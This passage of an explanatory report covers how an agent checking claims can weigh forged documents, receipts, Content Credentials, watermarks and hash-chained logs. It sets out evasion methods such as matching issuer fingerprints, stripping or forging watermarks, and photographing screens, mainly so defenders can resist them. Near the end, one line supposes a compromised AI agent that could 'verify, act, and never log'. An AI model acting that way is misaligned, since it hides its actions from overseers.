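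The altered part of a forged document is usually tiny. *AIForge-Doc* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of financial documents and forms in which an image model has repainted part of the page, with the changed pixels marked. *VeriOrigin* (2026) reports that in a sample of 100 of these pages, the forged fields covered a median of 0.8% of the page. That paper tests a method that gives the defender an advantage, because someone hides a signal in the genuine page before the forger gets it, and damage to the signal shows where the page was edited. The method outlined the altered fields almost perfectly on clean images, with an F1 of 0.955, but its F1 fell to 0.319 after fairly light JPEG compression.

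People are unreliable judges of receipts too. Participants in the SLED-1400 study rejected about half of the real ones. GPT4o-Receipt, a 2026 dataset of generated receipts, also includes a human study. *When the Forger Is the Judge: GPT-Image-2 Cannot Recognize Its Own Faked Documents*, a 2026 paper by Ren and colleagues with additional co-authors, compared financial forgeries with their originals and reached the conclusion in its title. This isn't very surprising, since generating a document and judging one are different tasks, and a model doesn't ordinarily keep a record of the images it has made. Eight of the nine existing detectors in AIGDoc also scored between 47% and 51.3% on documents from GPT-Image-2.

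To get past a check on appearance, a forger can pick the generator that detectors handle worst, as with photographs. With a PDF, it is easier to edit the text inside the file, which leaves no repainted pixels.

### How software built the file

Editing a PDF can leave traces that the page doesn't show. The file's metadata usually names the program that produced it and may give a modification date. The file also lists its fonts, and some editors save a change by appending a new revision to the old one. None of this is suspicious in itself. For example, some issuers add a revision whenever they sign a document.

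*TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that compares a file with genuine ones from the issuer it names. The paper's example is the sick-leave certificates that French online medical services send out as PDFs. The software learns an issuer's fingerprint from a set of certificates of known origin (20 for one of the issuers). The fingerprint records the programs and fonts that appear, the fonts that appear every time, the largest number of revisions, whether a modification date ever occurs, and where the QR code leads.

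Each departure from the fingerprint carries a score of up to 100. The software sorts its checks into groups, such as metadata or fonts, and gives each group the highest score of any rule that the file breaks. It then combines the groups:

**S = max( Σ wᵢsᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ , 0.9 × largest sᵢ )**

Here *sᵢ* is a group's score and *wᵢ* its weight. The first term is a weighted average, and the second keeps that average from hiding a single severe anomaly. In one example, a forger exported a certificate from the design program Canva, which wrote its name and a modification date into the metadata (85 points) and added a foreign font (65 points). The weighted average is only 37.9, but the second term is 0.9 × 85 = 76.5. A score above 69 counts as falsification, and a score above 49 and up to 69 calls for human review.

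The program flagged none of the 60 genuine certificates and all 300 forgeries by simulated attackers who used an ordinary editor, whether or not they also restored the metadata. But it passed all 60 forgeries by an attacker who knew the fingerprint and matched every value in it. Without the fingerprint, the same checks gave every file, genuine or forged, a score of 49.5.

The test was artificial, with two issuers that the researchers made up. Its rules are deterministic, so all files forged in the same way for the same issuer got the same result. The 300 successes therefore amount to ten distinct tests, five techniques on each of two issuers. The result for the attacker who matched the fingerprint is probably more durable. If genuine files always pass and one forger in five can match the fingerprint, a genuine file is 5 times as likely to pass as a forged one. If four in five can, it is 1.25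 times as likely.

That share may be rising, because anyone with a genuine certificate has a file containing most of the issuer's fingerprint, and a coding agent can read that file's structure. El Jakani and colleagues did not test forgeries made by agents, but they say the method can't detect a document recreated with the issuer's own software, or a false statement that passes through the issuer's real system. The method can also reject honest people, because after an issuer upgrades its software, its genuine documents will be flagged until someone updates the fingerprint.

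A digital signature from the issuer would be better evidence, but most of these certificates have none. A signature also doesn't fully protect a PDF. El Jakani and colleagues cite work from 2019 and 2021 in which researchers changed what a signed PDF displayed while the signature still appeared valid.

File checks work only if the agent gets the original file. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that some employees add false scanner marks to generated receipts. The marks make the receipt look like a scanned paper one, which would innocently explain why the file contains only an image. For bank statements, an agent can often ask for the bank's original PDF, which most honest account holders can download. A shop, however, may have given its customer only a paper receipt.

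### Sums and identifiers within a file

If a forger adds $2,000 to one deposit on a bank statement, the running balance from that line on, the closing balance and the month's total deposits will all be wrong unless the forger changes them too. A program can check these figures instantly, however good the page looks.

*DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for such contradictions as well as visual flaws. In its worked example, a doctored baseball card, the visual stage passed the table of statistics as genuine. The card lists 135 hits in 480 attempts and a batting average of .381, but those hits and attempts give an average of about .281. It also lists the player's birth year as 1987 and the start of the player's professional career as 1992.

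*Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report* (Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a forger replaces one clean word with another, the pixels may show no sign of the edit. Its system therefore starts with a visual detector, uses a language model to discard the detector's false alarms, and has a second model read the whole text for contradictions. The system came third in a 2026 competition. Discarding false alarms slightly raised the average overlap between the marked regions and the real edits, from 0.64 to 0.67. CogniCred, a 2026 benchmark, tests multimodal models on forged credentials that a checker can recognise only by reasoning about their content.

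Arithmetic is strong evidence because a genuine bank statement should add up. Looser reasoning is riskier. *SEED* (2026), which describes another system for the same competition, reproduces a sample report that lists a 5:00 a.m. meeting as "logical fraud" because it contradicts normal business practice. Some people do have meetings at that hour, so the misaligned "a.m." that the report also mentions is better evidence. An agent that freely invents reasons like the meeting time will find one in many honest documents. One alternative is a fixed set of rules that a person can inspect, and *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether language models can write such rules as code.

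A careful forger recalculates the totals, which is easy with software. A better method is to leave the amounts alone and change only whom they belong to, as the coding agents did with the 47 documents. That edit can't introduce arithmetic errors, but it can make identifiers wrong, and several in those documents were.

### Agreement across files, and what underwriters noticed

Ren and colleagues hired three freelancers with experience as underwriters or loan processors and gave each one an applicant's package of 42 to 47 forged files. The reviewers knew the work was for research, but nobody told them the files had been altered. They had to check identity and income, note any problems, including doubts about authenticity, and give a verdict on each file. Of their 132 verdicts, 115 were "Clear", 15 were "Suspicious" and two were "Insufficient information".

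The team then compared every stated concern with the genuine original. Only 14 of the 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern supported by an actual edit, and all 14 involved mismatched identifiers. For example, an account number might end in different digits in two parts of one statement, or a taxpayer number might differ between two forms. The team knowingly left in these mismatches, which the editing process had introduced.

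| Mismatch available to the reviewer | Judgements | With a supported concern |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 (39.1%) |
| Only between files | 78 | 5 (6.4%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

Reviewers caught far fewer mismatches when they had to compare two files. None reported that account numbers differed between bank statements and payslips. Software could compare every number in a package with every other, and the team's own checks found a mismatch in 101 of the 132 files, but those checks could refer to the originals, which an agent would not have. Genuine documents can also disagree, because honest applicants have several accounts and old addresses, and issuers hide different digits of the same number. The study did not measure how often an automatic comparison would raise a false alarm.

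When reviewers objected to how a file looked, they never identified an actual edit. They said that seven savings statements looked cropped or edited, or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. They suspected three other files only because of details that were true of the real account holder, such as an empty brokerage account.

The study has no genuine files for comparison, so it gives only an upper limit on the likelihood ratio for a "Clear" verdict. The reviewers marked 87% of the forged files "Clear". Even if they would have cleared every genuine file, the ratio would be 1 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.15. If the odds that a file is genuine were 19 to 1 before the review, a "Clear" verdict would raise them to at most about 22 to 1.

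Three reviewers are far too few to represent a profession. They earned $25 or $30 for a task advertised as taking one to three hours, and nobody recorded how long they spent. All the source documents belonged to the study's first author, who alone judged which concerns the edits supported. One reviewer sent in a corrected file that changed 18 "Suspicious" verdicts to "Clear". The researchers come from Scam.ai, a company that develops document-fraud detection, so they have an interest in showing that human review falls short.

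Counting by file may also make the reviewers look worse than they were. A lender decides on an applicant as a whole, so one well-founded concern could be enough to stop a loan. The pooled results do not show whether each of the three packages had at least one of the 14 supported concerns.

A forger could respond to this check by replacing each identifier with the same new value wherever it appears. That would have removed every cue behind the 14 supported concerns. Ren and colleagues did not test such a package, and they note that the reviewers might have noticed something else. Even if the files agreed with each other, that would not show they came from the bank, so the team recommends records that the issuer confirms.

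### Identity documents in a single upload

Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, argues that people may be overestimating the threat from image generators. Passports and identity cards are manufactured objects that may have a laser-engraved portrait, background lettering too small to read without magnification, or ink that glitters in ordinary light. Vinogradov asked public models, including Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2, to invent identity documents, place a clean template in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add text.

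The models reproduced the layout and colours but smoothed away security patterns, distorted tiny lettering and made engraved portraits look like greyscale digital photographs. When asked for a Californian driving licence, several added pictures of bears. Vinogradov concludes that off-the-shelf models pose a limited threat where a checker examines materials and textures.

An expert inspected selected examples but did not measure how many forgeries a checker would accept or try any of them on a working verification system. The finding is still credible for an examiner who holds the card or has a very sharp picture of it, but much less so for an agent that sees one uploaded photograph. A still image can't show how a hologram changes when the card tilts, and blur or compression can make real microscopic lettering as illegible as the fake kind. Vinogradov accepts that poor images hide the features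 that matter. Honest people also send blurry photographs, so an agent should ask for a better one instead of treating blur as a sign of fraud.

Forgers don't have to use a generator for the whole document. Vinogradov examined samples from two underground services, OnlyFake and VerifTools, and thinks both mainly insert new names and portraits into templates of real documents. OnlyFake advertises "neural networks", and according to press reports, its documents have passed identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges and payment companies. An expert examining these documents closely could still find discrepancies, but the reports suggest that some automated checks missed them.

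Vinogradov's recommendations, which draw on guidance from Singapore's financial regulator, include a minimum image resolution and a short video of the document being tilted. The video shows the agent the hologram in motion, which is hard to fake with a template and a photo editor. The study did not test AI-generated video, so it is unclear how much harder the video request makes forgery.

### Screenshots and generated interfaces

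An agent can apply even fewer of these checks to a screenshot of a payment or a chat. The image has none of the structure of a PDF. It shows only what the claimant chose to capture, so there may be no total to check and no second mention of an account number to compare. Fu and colleagues left screenshots for future work. Existing detectors did no better than guessing on their born-digital pages, which are the nearest equivalent.

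Instead of altering a web page, someone can ask an image generator for the whole screen. In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent 11 generators 669 harmful requests, including some for fabricated records and simulated app interfaces. The generators refused 2.45% of them on average, and the strictest, GPT Image 2, refused 5.38%. Those rates also cover other types of request, such as diagrams of dangerous procedures, so the rate for false records alone could differ.

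AI judges rated how well each picture would serve its harmful purpose, and fabricated evidence scored lowest of the five categories, at 3.57 out of 5. The judges did not test whether any picture would pass a real check. In a separate comparison, people rated pictures as more useful for the harmful purpose than the same content in plain text, and the gap was largest for fabricated evidence and simulated interfaces. An agent that asks for a screenshot instead of a typed statement may therefore make a false claim more credible without making it much harder to produce.

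A screen recording that moves through several pages is somewhat harder to fake than a screenshot because the pages have to be consistent, but the claimant still controls the screen. The original file, or confirmation from the company that sent or received the payment, would be better evidence.

### AI-made expense receipts

The most widely quoted figures on false receipts come from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), AI-made receipts accounted for none of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 and 70.8% by mid-May 2026. ICAEW (2025), a British accountancy body, reports that AppZen's figure for September 2025 was about 14%.

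The 70.8% is a share of the fake documents that AppZen's software caught, so the headline overstates what it means. Much expense fraud needs no fake document. In a survey that PYMNTS also reports, more than a quarter of American employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, which can be done with a genuine receipt. The 70.8% figure would also rise if AppZen's software became better at recognising AI-made receipts. AppZen's chief technology officer told Treasury News Network that fake receipts are still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

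The sums are also small. AppZen's figure rests on 1,471 AI-made receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies, worth $148,143 in total, or about $850 per company and $200 per employee. The average AI-made receipt was for about $100, compared with $182 for older fakes, which people generally made from templates on specialist websites (Gaetano, 2026, *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars*). AppZen thinks employees deliberately keep claims below the limit under which a company approves them automatically. One person submitted 45 false receipts averaging just under $50. A limit on each employee's running total might stop such a person where a limit on each receipt would not.

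The survey gives a very different impression of how common the practice is. Emburse, another seller of expense software, commissioned it, and 40% of the American employees who answered said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. PYMNTS reports that 19% "of those employees" invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a lost receipt. These add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of everyone surveyed. Those who recreated a lost receipt may have used forged evidence to support a true claim. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* (2026) gives a figure of 29% for Britain, but the question there also covered altering a receipt.

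The two companies' numbers are hard to reconcile. AppZen caught about four employees at each affected company, while Emburse's result would imply 400 in an American company of 1,000 people. AppZen's software may miss nearly all the false receipts, the survey may greatly exaggerate the practice, or both may be partly true. Both companies sell protection against the problem, and an agent can't use either figure to estimate reliably how many expense claims are false.

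The best detector in AIGDoc scored 99.5% on documents generated by one model, Seedream 4.5, so PYMNTS goes too far when it also claims that a generated receipt leaves nothing to detect in the image. But an employee could use GPT-Image-2 instead. A company can avoid relying on image detection by comparing each receipt with the card payment record.

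## Signed photographs and watermarks

Detectors look for signs of forgery in a file whose history is unknown. A phone can remove some of the guesswork by attaching a signed history to each picture at capture, and an image generator can do the same by hiding a watermark in each picture it makes. If all cameras and generators did this, an agent could sort most photographs by checking for signed histories and watermarks, but most photographs that reach an agent now have neither.

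The main standard for signed histories comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other organisations founded in 2021. A record in its format is called a Content Credential.

### What a credential contains and what it proves

C2PA (2025) describes a credential as having three parts. One part, the *assertions*, consists of statements about the file, such as which device made it and what edits followed. The specification lists 20 standard assertions and lets companies define their own. Every credential must have at least two assertions, one that lists actions such as "created" or "edited" and one, the *hard binding*, that holds a hash of the file.

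The second part is the *claim*, a structure that connects the assertions to the signer. The third part is the signature on the claim. Together they stop anyone from altering an assertion, or moving the credential to a different picture, without a validator (a program that checks credentials) detecting it. When an editing program that supports the standard crops the picture, it writes a new credential and includes the old one as an *ingredient*, so each such edit adds to the picture's recorded history.

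A validator also needs a *trust list* of organisations whose certificates it should accept. Goedecke, a software engineer who defends the standard on a personal blog, counted only 26 certificates on C2PA's official list in mid-2026. C2PA froze an older interim list on 1 January 2026, but pictures signed while that list's certificates were current still count as valid under the older rules.

Under version 2.0 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, a validator first finds the most recent credential and its claim. It then checks the signature, the timestamp, the certificate's revocation status, the assertions and the ingredients. Finally, it compares the recorded hash with the picture.

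If every check passes, the agent knows which key signed the file and that the protected parts have not changed since. C2PA states that a credential doesn't establish whether the recorded history is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

If the buyer's photo of the broken mug has a valid credential from a phone, the buyer probably didn't copy it from a website or use an AI editor to add the crack. The buyer could still have staged the damage or photographed a mug from another shop.

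The agent also has to read the assertions, because image generators attach credentials too. A generated picture of a cracked mug may have a valid credential that records its AI origin. A system that checks only that the credential is valid would accept the picture.

### From the camera to the agent

Suppose the buyer photographs the mug with a phone that supports the standard. If the buyer emails the original file as an attachment, the credential will probably arrive intact. But it can be lost in many ways. The buyer may crop the picture in an app that doesn't support the standard, or send it through a messaging app that compresses it. A screenshot of the picture is a new file with no credential. The shop's own upload form may shrink the image before storing it.

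*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that screenshots, re-encoding and most methods of uploading remove credentials. C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against complete removal. A dishonest buyer can therefore delete a credential that discloses AI generation, and the file will look like an ordinary photograph sent through a messaging app.

Even an intact credential may not reach the agent, because a multimodal model normally receives only the picture. The shop therefore needs a separate program to validate the original upload and pass the result to the agent.

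An agent learns little from a missing credential if most honest buyers' photographs lack one. Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of honest buyers' photographs arrive with a valid credential from a camera or phone, and 0.2% of dishonest buyers' do. A valid credential then has a likelihood ratio of 20, which would raise the odds that a buyer is honest from 19:1 to 380:1. A missing credential has a ratio of 0.96 ÷ 0.998, or about 0.96, which would lower the odds from 19:1 to about 18:1. An agent that marked down every photograph without a credential would penalise 96% of honest buyers for the phones and apps they use.

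A credential whose hash no longer matches is also weak evidence of fraud, because ordinary compression can cause the mismatch. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that shows a red light for a hash mismatch and an orange one for a missing credential. If a claims agent used the same colours, some honest buyers would get a red light because the app they sent the picture through had compressed it.

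C2PA allows for lost credentials to be recovered from a copy in an online store. The signer can hide an identifying watermark in the picture, which a validator can use to look up the copy. A validator can also use a *fingerprint* calculated from the picture's general appearance, but it may match a similar picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result. Young and colleagues consider combining a securely signed credential with a watermark the most promising way to get high-confidence results.

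A recovered credential describes the original file. If the agent's copy has been through a messaging app, its hash won't match, and the agent can't tell from the hash alone whether someone has also edited the mug in the photo. It would need to compare the copy with a trustworthy version of the original.

### The Nikon Z6 III

A camera's signature is only as reliable as the camera's control over what it signs. Nikon released Content Credentials for its Z6 III camera on 27 August 2025, as part of a new authentication service. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, one of the shooting modes could incorporate an image from another camera without signing enabled. The Z6 III signed the result, and a public verification site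 accepted it.

Horshack got the signature without breaking the cryptography, because the camera's software used the key to sign something it shouldn't have. Horshack later got a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

Nikon suspended the service, but cameras that already had certificates could keep signing photographs as long as their owners didn't connect them to Nikon's cloud. In September the company told customers it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz et al., 2026) dates the revocation itself to November.

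Revocation had less effect than it should have, because the available validators did not check for it by default. When Horshack forced the check, the false pictures failed validation. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues tested one of the pictures with two C2PA-certified validators. Adobe's tool labeled the signature valid and Verifieddit labeled it invalid, but neither reported the revocation.

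Honest owners were also affected, because Nikon told them that the credentials on pictures they had already taken could no longer serve as proof. This was probably unavoidable, since the flaw had been there from the first day and nobody could tell from a signature whether the camera had taken the picture. Nikon promised to announce when the service resumed, but it was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

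### Timestamps, revocation and conflicting validators

The Nikon picture is one example in a much broader critique by Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined the specification, the validators and C2PA's certification programme. They also made the first formal model of the protocol, a mathematical description that software can search for possible attacks. In their summary, subtitled *Why the C2PA Specifications Fall Short*, they conclude that nobody should yet rely on the system for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

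One of the attacks changes a signed photograph's date. A signer can ask an outside timestamp authority to certify that the file and its credential existed at a given moment. But nothing in the signed data refers to that timestamp, so someone else can replace it, and validators then display the new date without a warning. An authority certifies the current time, so the main danger for a shop is that an old photograph could appear recent. A signed picture of a mug that broke last year might seem to date from the day after delivery.

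Golaszewski and colleagues suggest recording the time in a signed assertion instead, which would protect it from later changes. The date would then depend on the device's clock, which the owner may be able to set. A shop with its own camera app could avoid relying on either date by having the app include a nonce from the agent in a custom assertion, which C2PA allows. The nonce would show that the signature was new.

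Revocation checks are optional because of privacy concerns. In the only method the specification permits, the validator asks the certificate's issuer about a particular certificate, which could tell the issuer whose pictures someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that published lists of revoked certificates would be more private, but the specification forbids them. C2PA recommends that the signing device fetch the certificate's status and store it with the picture. If someone steals a key, the stored status helps show which pictures the owner signed before the theft. It wouldn't have helped with the Nikon camera, whose certificates were valid when it signed the false pictures.

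A signature may not cover every part of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photograph's location in an unprotected area so that users could remove it for privacy. The researchers changed the location, and a certified validator displayed the false one without a warning. An insurer checking a photograph of a damaged car could therefore be shown the wrong city.

Unaltered files can also fail verification. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed it. Such failures happen partly because certificates expire. A claimant who submits a picture soon after taking it is unlikely to have this problem, but it matters if a dispute reaches court years later.

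C2PA (2026) says its conformance programme is meant to ensure that products handle credentials accurately. But Golaszewski and colleagues found that certification under the programme relied mainly on companies' own reports, and that nobody examined how a product worked or checked its source code. They studied an early version of the programme, so it may have become stricter since.

C2PA doesn't appear to have answered the analysis publicly. Its list of announcements up to the end of July 2026 contains no reply, and its paper answering common criticisms came out in September 2025, seven months before the analysis. According to Golaszewski and colleagues, the Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, incorporate some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026),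 published in July, still links to version 2.4.

The conclusion that C2PA meets none of its security goals rests largely on a case in which an attacker has a compromised key and the validator doesn't check for revocation, so it is less serious for a shop than it sounds. Without such a key, the attacks on timestamps and locations don't let anyone replace the picture of the mug. An agent's operator can turn on revocation checks, accept only certificates on the official trust list and ignore unprotected fields. Ignoring those fields is hard with an off-the-shelf validator that displays every field the same way.

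### Watermarks

Finding a watermark in a picture suggests that AI made or altered it, the opposite of what a camera's credential shows. The watermark consists of small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a decoder can read, and it can survive compression that would remove a credential.

An unmarked picture is unlikely to pass as watermarked by chance. Meta's Pixel Seal, for example, hides 256 bits in a picture. Its decoder reads that many bits from any picture, marked or not, and about half of those from an unmarked picture match by luck. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) counted a mark as present when more than 75% of the bits matched. If the bits from an unmarked picture were independent coin tosses, the chance of passing that threshold would be below one in a hundred trillion. Their 500 unmarked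 pictures averaged 50.2%, with a low of 41.0%, about the spread coin tosses would give.

A genuine watermark match doesn't always mean the claim is false. An honest buyer might use an AI tool to brighten a dark photograph, and the tool might add a watermark to the result. Companies also use watermarks to recover the credentials of real photographs, so the agent needs to know what a particular watermark means.

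Suppose the agent finds an AI watermark in 30% of dishonest buyers' photographs and 0.5% of honest buyers'. If 5% of claims are false, as in the earlier examples, finding a mark reduces the odds that the claim is true from 19 to 1 to about 1 to 3. Roughly a quarter of the marked photographs would still come from honest buyers, so it would be fairer for the agent to ask for the unedited original than to refuse the claim outright. Finding no mark raises the odds only to about 27 to 1.

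Even that small increase disappears if forgers use generators that don't leave marks, and many don't. An audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of the AI image generators surveyed. An agent also needs the right decoder for each company's watermark. Companies have a reason to restrict access to their decoders, because a forger who can query one freely can keep altering a picture until the decoder no longer detects the mark.

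Forgers can also remove watermarks. The winning entry in a 2024 competition removed several kinds of watermark by redrawing pictures with generative AI, and the pictures still looked good. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. A casual user is unlikely to go to this trouble, particularly when they can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks. An organised fraudster could build removal into the software that prepares every claim.

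Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, in which a forged watermark makes a real photograph appear synthetic. Researchers have copied watermarks onto other pictures when the watermarking tool was open source. In a refund dispute, a seller could add an AI watermark to the buyer's genuine photograph and present it as proof of fraud, so a marketplace should test only its own stored copy of what the buyer uploaded.

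### A valid credential with a contradictory watermark

Checking a picture for both credentials and a watermark can give contradictory answers, because the two systems work separately. To demonstrate this, Nemecek and colleagues generated 500 pictures, watermarked them with Pixel Seal and signed them with two different credentials. One disclosed the AI generator. The other recorded only that someone had edited the picture in a photo editor. It left out the field for how the picture originated, which the specification allows.

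All 500 pictures with the misleading credential passed the signature check, and all 500 still had a readable watermark. When the researchers submitted an example to a public verification site, the site displayed it as human-edited and didn't mention AI. The watermark also survived compression, cropping and a simulated screenshot when the researchers applied these before signing. In the worst case, the decoder recovered about 90% of the watermark's bits.

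The researchers then combined the two checks and flagged any picture that had an AI watermark but no AI disclosure. This classified all 3,500 test files correctly, which isn't surprising, since they had added the signals themselves and chosen a very robust watermark. The test included no genuine camera photographs with valid credentials, so it didn't measure how often the combined check would flag an honest picture that had been through an AI tool.

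The researchers also signed the pictures with a certificate they had made themselves, so the verification site warned that it didn't recognise the issuer. An agent that accepts only certificates on the trust list would have rejected all the pictures. Nemecek and colleagues argue that a forger could get a trusted signature by opening a generated picture in a mainstream editor, changing it slightly and exporting it. That seems plausible, but they didn't test whether the editor would add its own disclosure.

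To guard against this, an agent can require a credential that records a camera or phone taking the photograph, since the misleading credential recorded only an edit. It can also check for a watermark even when the photograph has a credential. Origin Lens checks for a watermark automatically only when there is no credential, so it would probably miss the contradiction.

| | AI watermark found | No watermark found |
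|---|---|---|
| **Credential records capture by a camera or phone** | A contradiction, so a person should look at the original | Evidence that the device took the picture, though the scene may be staged or recaptured |
| **Credential discloses AI** | Strong evidence of AI origin | Good evidence of AI origin |
| **No credential** | Good evidence that an AI tool processed the picture | Almost no information |

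*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends investigating when a picture doesn't match its signed history. This is sensible for a claims agent too, because innocent use of an AI editing tool may explain the mismatch.

### Photographing a screen and signing at the sensor

Recapture, which means photographing a screen or print, may be the easiest way to get a valid credential for a false picture. A buyer could display a generated picture of a cracked mug on a monitor and photograph it with a phone that signs its photos. Revocation checks and better timestamps don't help, because the key is uncompromised, the file is unaltered, and the phone did take the photograph. Loth and colleagues list this as an open problem for Content Credentials, and Goedecke mentions it as a possible attack, though one that would take care to make convincing.

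The photograph may show reflections or interference patterns from the screen's pixels. A short video that moves around the mug is harder to fake this way, because a still picture on a monitor doesn't reveal the mug's sides as the camera moves. Without such a check, a casual user needs little more than a few minutes and a suitable phone for recapture.

This is why the likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier example might not last. That ratio depends on few dishonest buyers obtaining a credential. If a shop made signed photographs compulsory, dishonest buyers would have a reason to get one. If 95% of honest buyers and 60% of dishonest buyers then supplied a signed photograph, the ratio would be only about 1.6.

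Jang (2025) explains in *Signing Right Away* that the image sensor in most phones and cameras sends its data to the processor without encryption or authentication. A skilled attacker with access to the hardware can therefore feed a different picture into that connection. A signing app would then produce a valid signature, because software can establish at most that it received these pixels on this device.

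Jang proposes to protect the whole route from the sensor to the finished file:

1. The sensor and the processor confirm each other's identity cryptographically, which should exclude a substitute sensor.
2. The sensor encrypts each frame and adds a code that reveals any change on the way.
3. A number on each frame prevents someone from sending an old frame again.
4. The processor decrypts, converts and signs the picture inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the chip. The secret key never leaves it.

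Keeping the key there addresses a known weakness. Jang cites work by the security firm ElcomSoft, which extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras, defeating their image authentication systems.

The design is a proposal backed by some prototyping, and nobody has deployed it. Jang overstates the link to reality by calling it "unbreakable", since a sensor that photographs a monitor records real light even if the picture on the screen is false. The design also relies on the software inside the protected area. If that software accepted stored images from elsewhere, as the Nikon camera's did, the hardware would securely sign a false picture.

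Young and colleagues agree that secure hardware is needed, and conclude that an ordinary camera without a connection cannot provide high-confidence evidence of where a picture came from. Under C2PA's conformance programme, a signing certificate records the security level of the product that uses it. An agent could therefore give less weight to a signature from an ordinary app than to one from a device with protected hardware. This works only if the certificate describes the device accurately, which attestation would have to establish.

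### Adoption and marking laws

C2PA's published adoption figures count organisations, so they are poor evidence of how many claimants could supply a signed photograph. In September 2025 the coalition said it had more than 300 participants. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, reported a larger membership in *5,000 members*. Neither figure measures how many people own a phone or camera that signs photographs, or how many have the feature turned on.

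Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with Content Credentials. Sony has added them to some cameras and Google to the Pixel 10 Pro, and Adobe's Photoshop can attach them to edited pictures. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026), but membership doesn't mean that a photograph keeps its credential when someone uploads it. A shop whose customers use all sorts of phones can welcome signed photographs but can't yet reasonably require them.

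The law promotes watermarks and other AI labels more than signed photographs. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable form. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this requirement from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market, so the requirement may not yet apply to all older ones.

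California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, starts to apply on the same date and requires large providers of AI generators to embed a hidden disclosure in their images and offer a free tool to detect it. From January 2027, large online platforms must not knowingly strip provenance data if keeping it is technically feasible. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users attach a signed record to what they capture.

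These laws should help an agent catch casual users who ask a mainstream chatbot for a picture of a broken mug. They have much less effect on someone who runs an openly available model at home and turns off its built-in watermark, as Nemecek and colleagues did with the generator in their experiment.

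## Logs, emails and records confirmed by their source

Suppose a company that rents a web server tells the hosting firm's support agent that the server was unreachable for 50 minutes, and asks for a credit on its bill. As proof it pastes in the server's log, a list of timed entries. A log is plain text, so the company could easily edit it to make a 20-minute outage look like 50 minutes. A language model can also write a thousand lines in which the times, addresses and error codes all agree, so consistency within the log is almost no evidence that it is real. Because forging a log takes almost no effort, a plausible one is about as likely to accompany a false claim as a true one, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The log is still useful because it gives the agent exact times to look up in the hosting firm's own records.

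### Hash-chained logs

A *hash chain* makes it harder to change a log after the event. For each entry, the logging software calculates a hash from the previous hash and the text of the entry:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry(i))**

H is the hash function, the symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of text end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Suppose the customer's true log has three entries, and the customer later changes the second to make the outage look longer. (The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.)

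| i | Entry | Original h(i) | h(i) after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 server unreachable | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:20 server reachable, changed to 09:50 | a94b | 31f0 |
| 3 | 10:00 backup finished | 05d2 | e867 |

If the customer changes the entry and leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recalculates them will find the mismatch. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, tested such an edit on a chained audit log, and the software detected it. But the hash formula is public, so a customer who controls the log can recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards and hand over a chain with no mismatches.

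The chain exposes the change only if someone else holds an earlier hash. If the customer's server sent 05d2 to the hosting firm at 10:01, a log that ends in e867 can't be the same log. A copy of 7c1e alone would not help, because it covers only the first entry. If the server sends a hash every hour, a dishonest customer has at most an hour to rewrite an entry.

Even then, the chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The customer could have shut the server down deliberately, or fed the logging program false entries from the start. Attestation by the machine's hardware may narrow the possibilities by showing which logging software was running. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody logged. Gopalakrishna raises this problem for systems in which many agents check evidence separately, since a compromised agent could "verify, act, and never log", and suggests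 that each checker return a signed receipt to a shared log.

### Signed email

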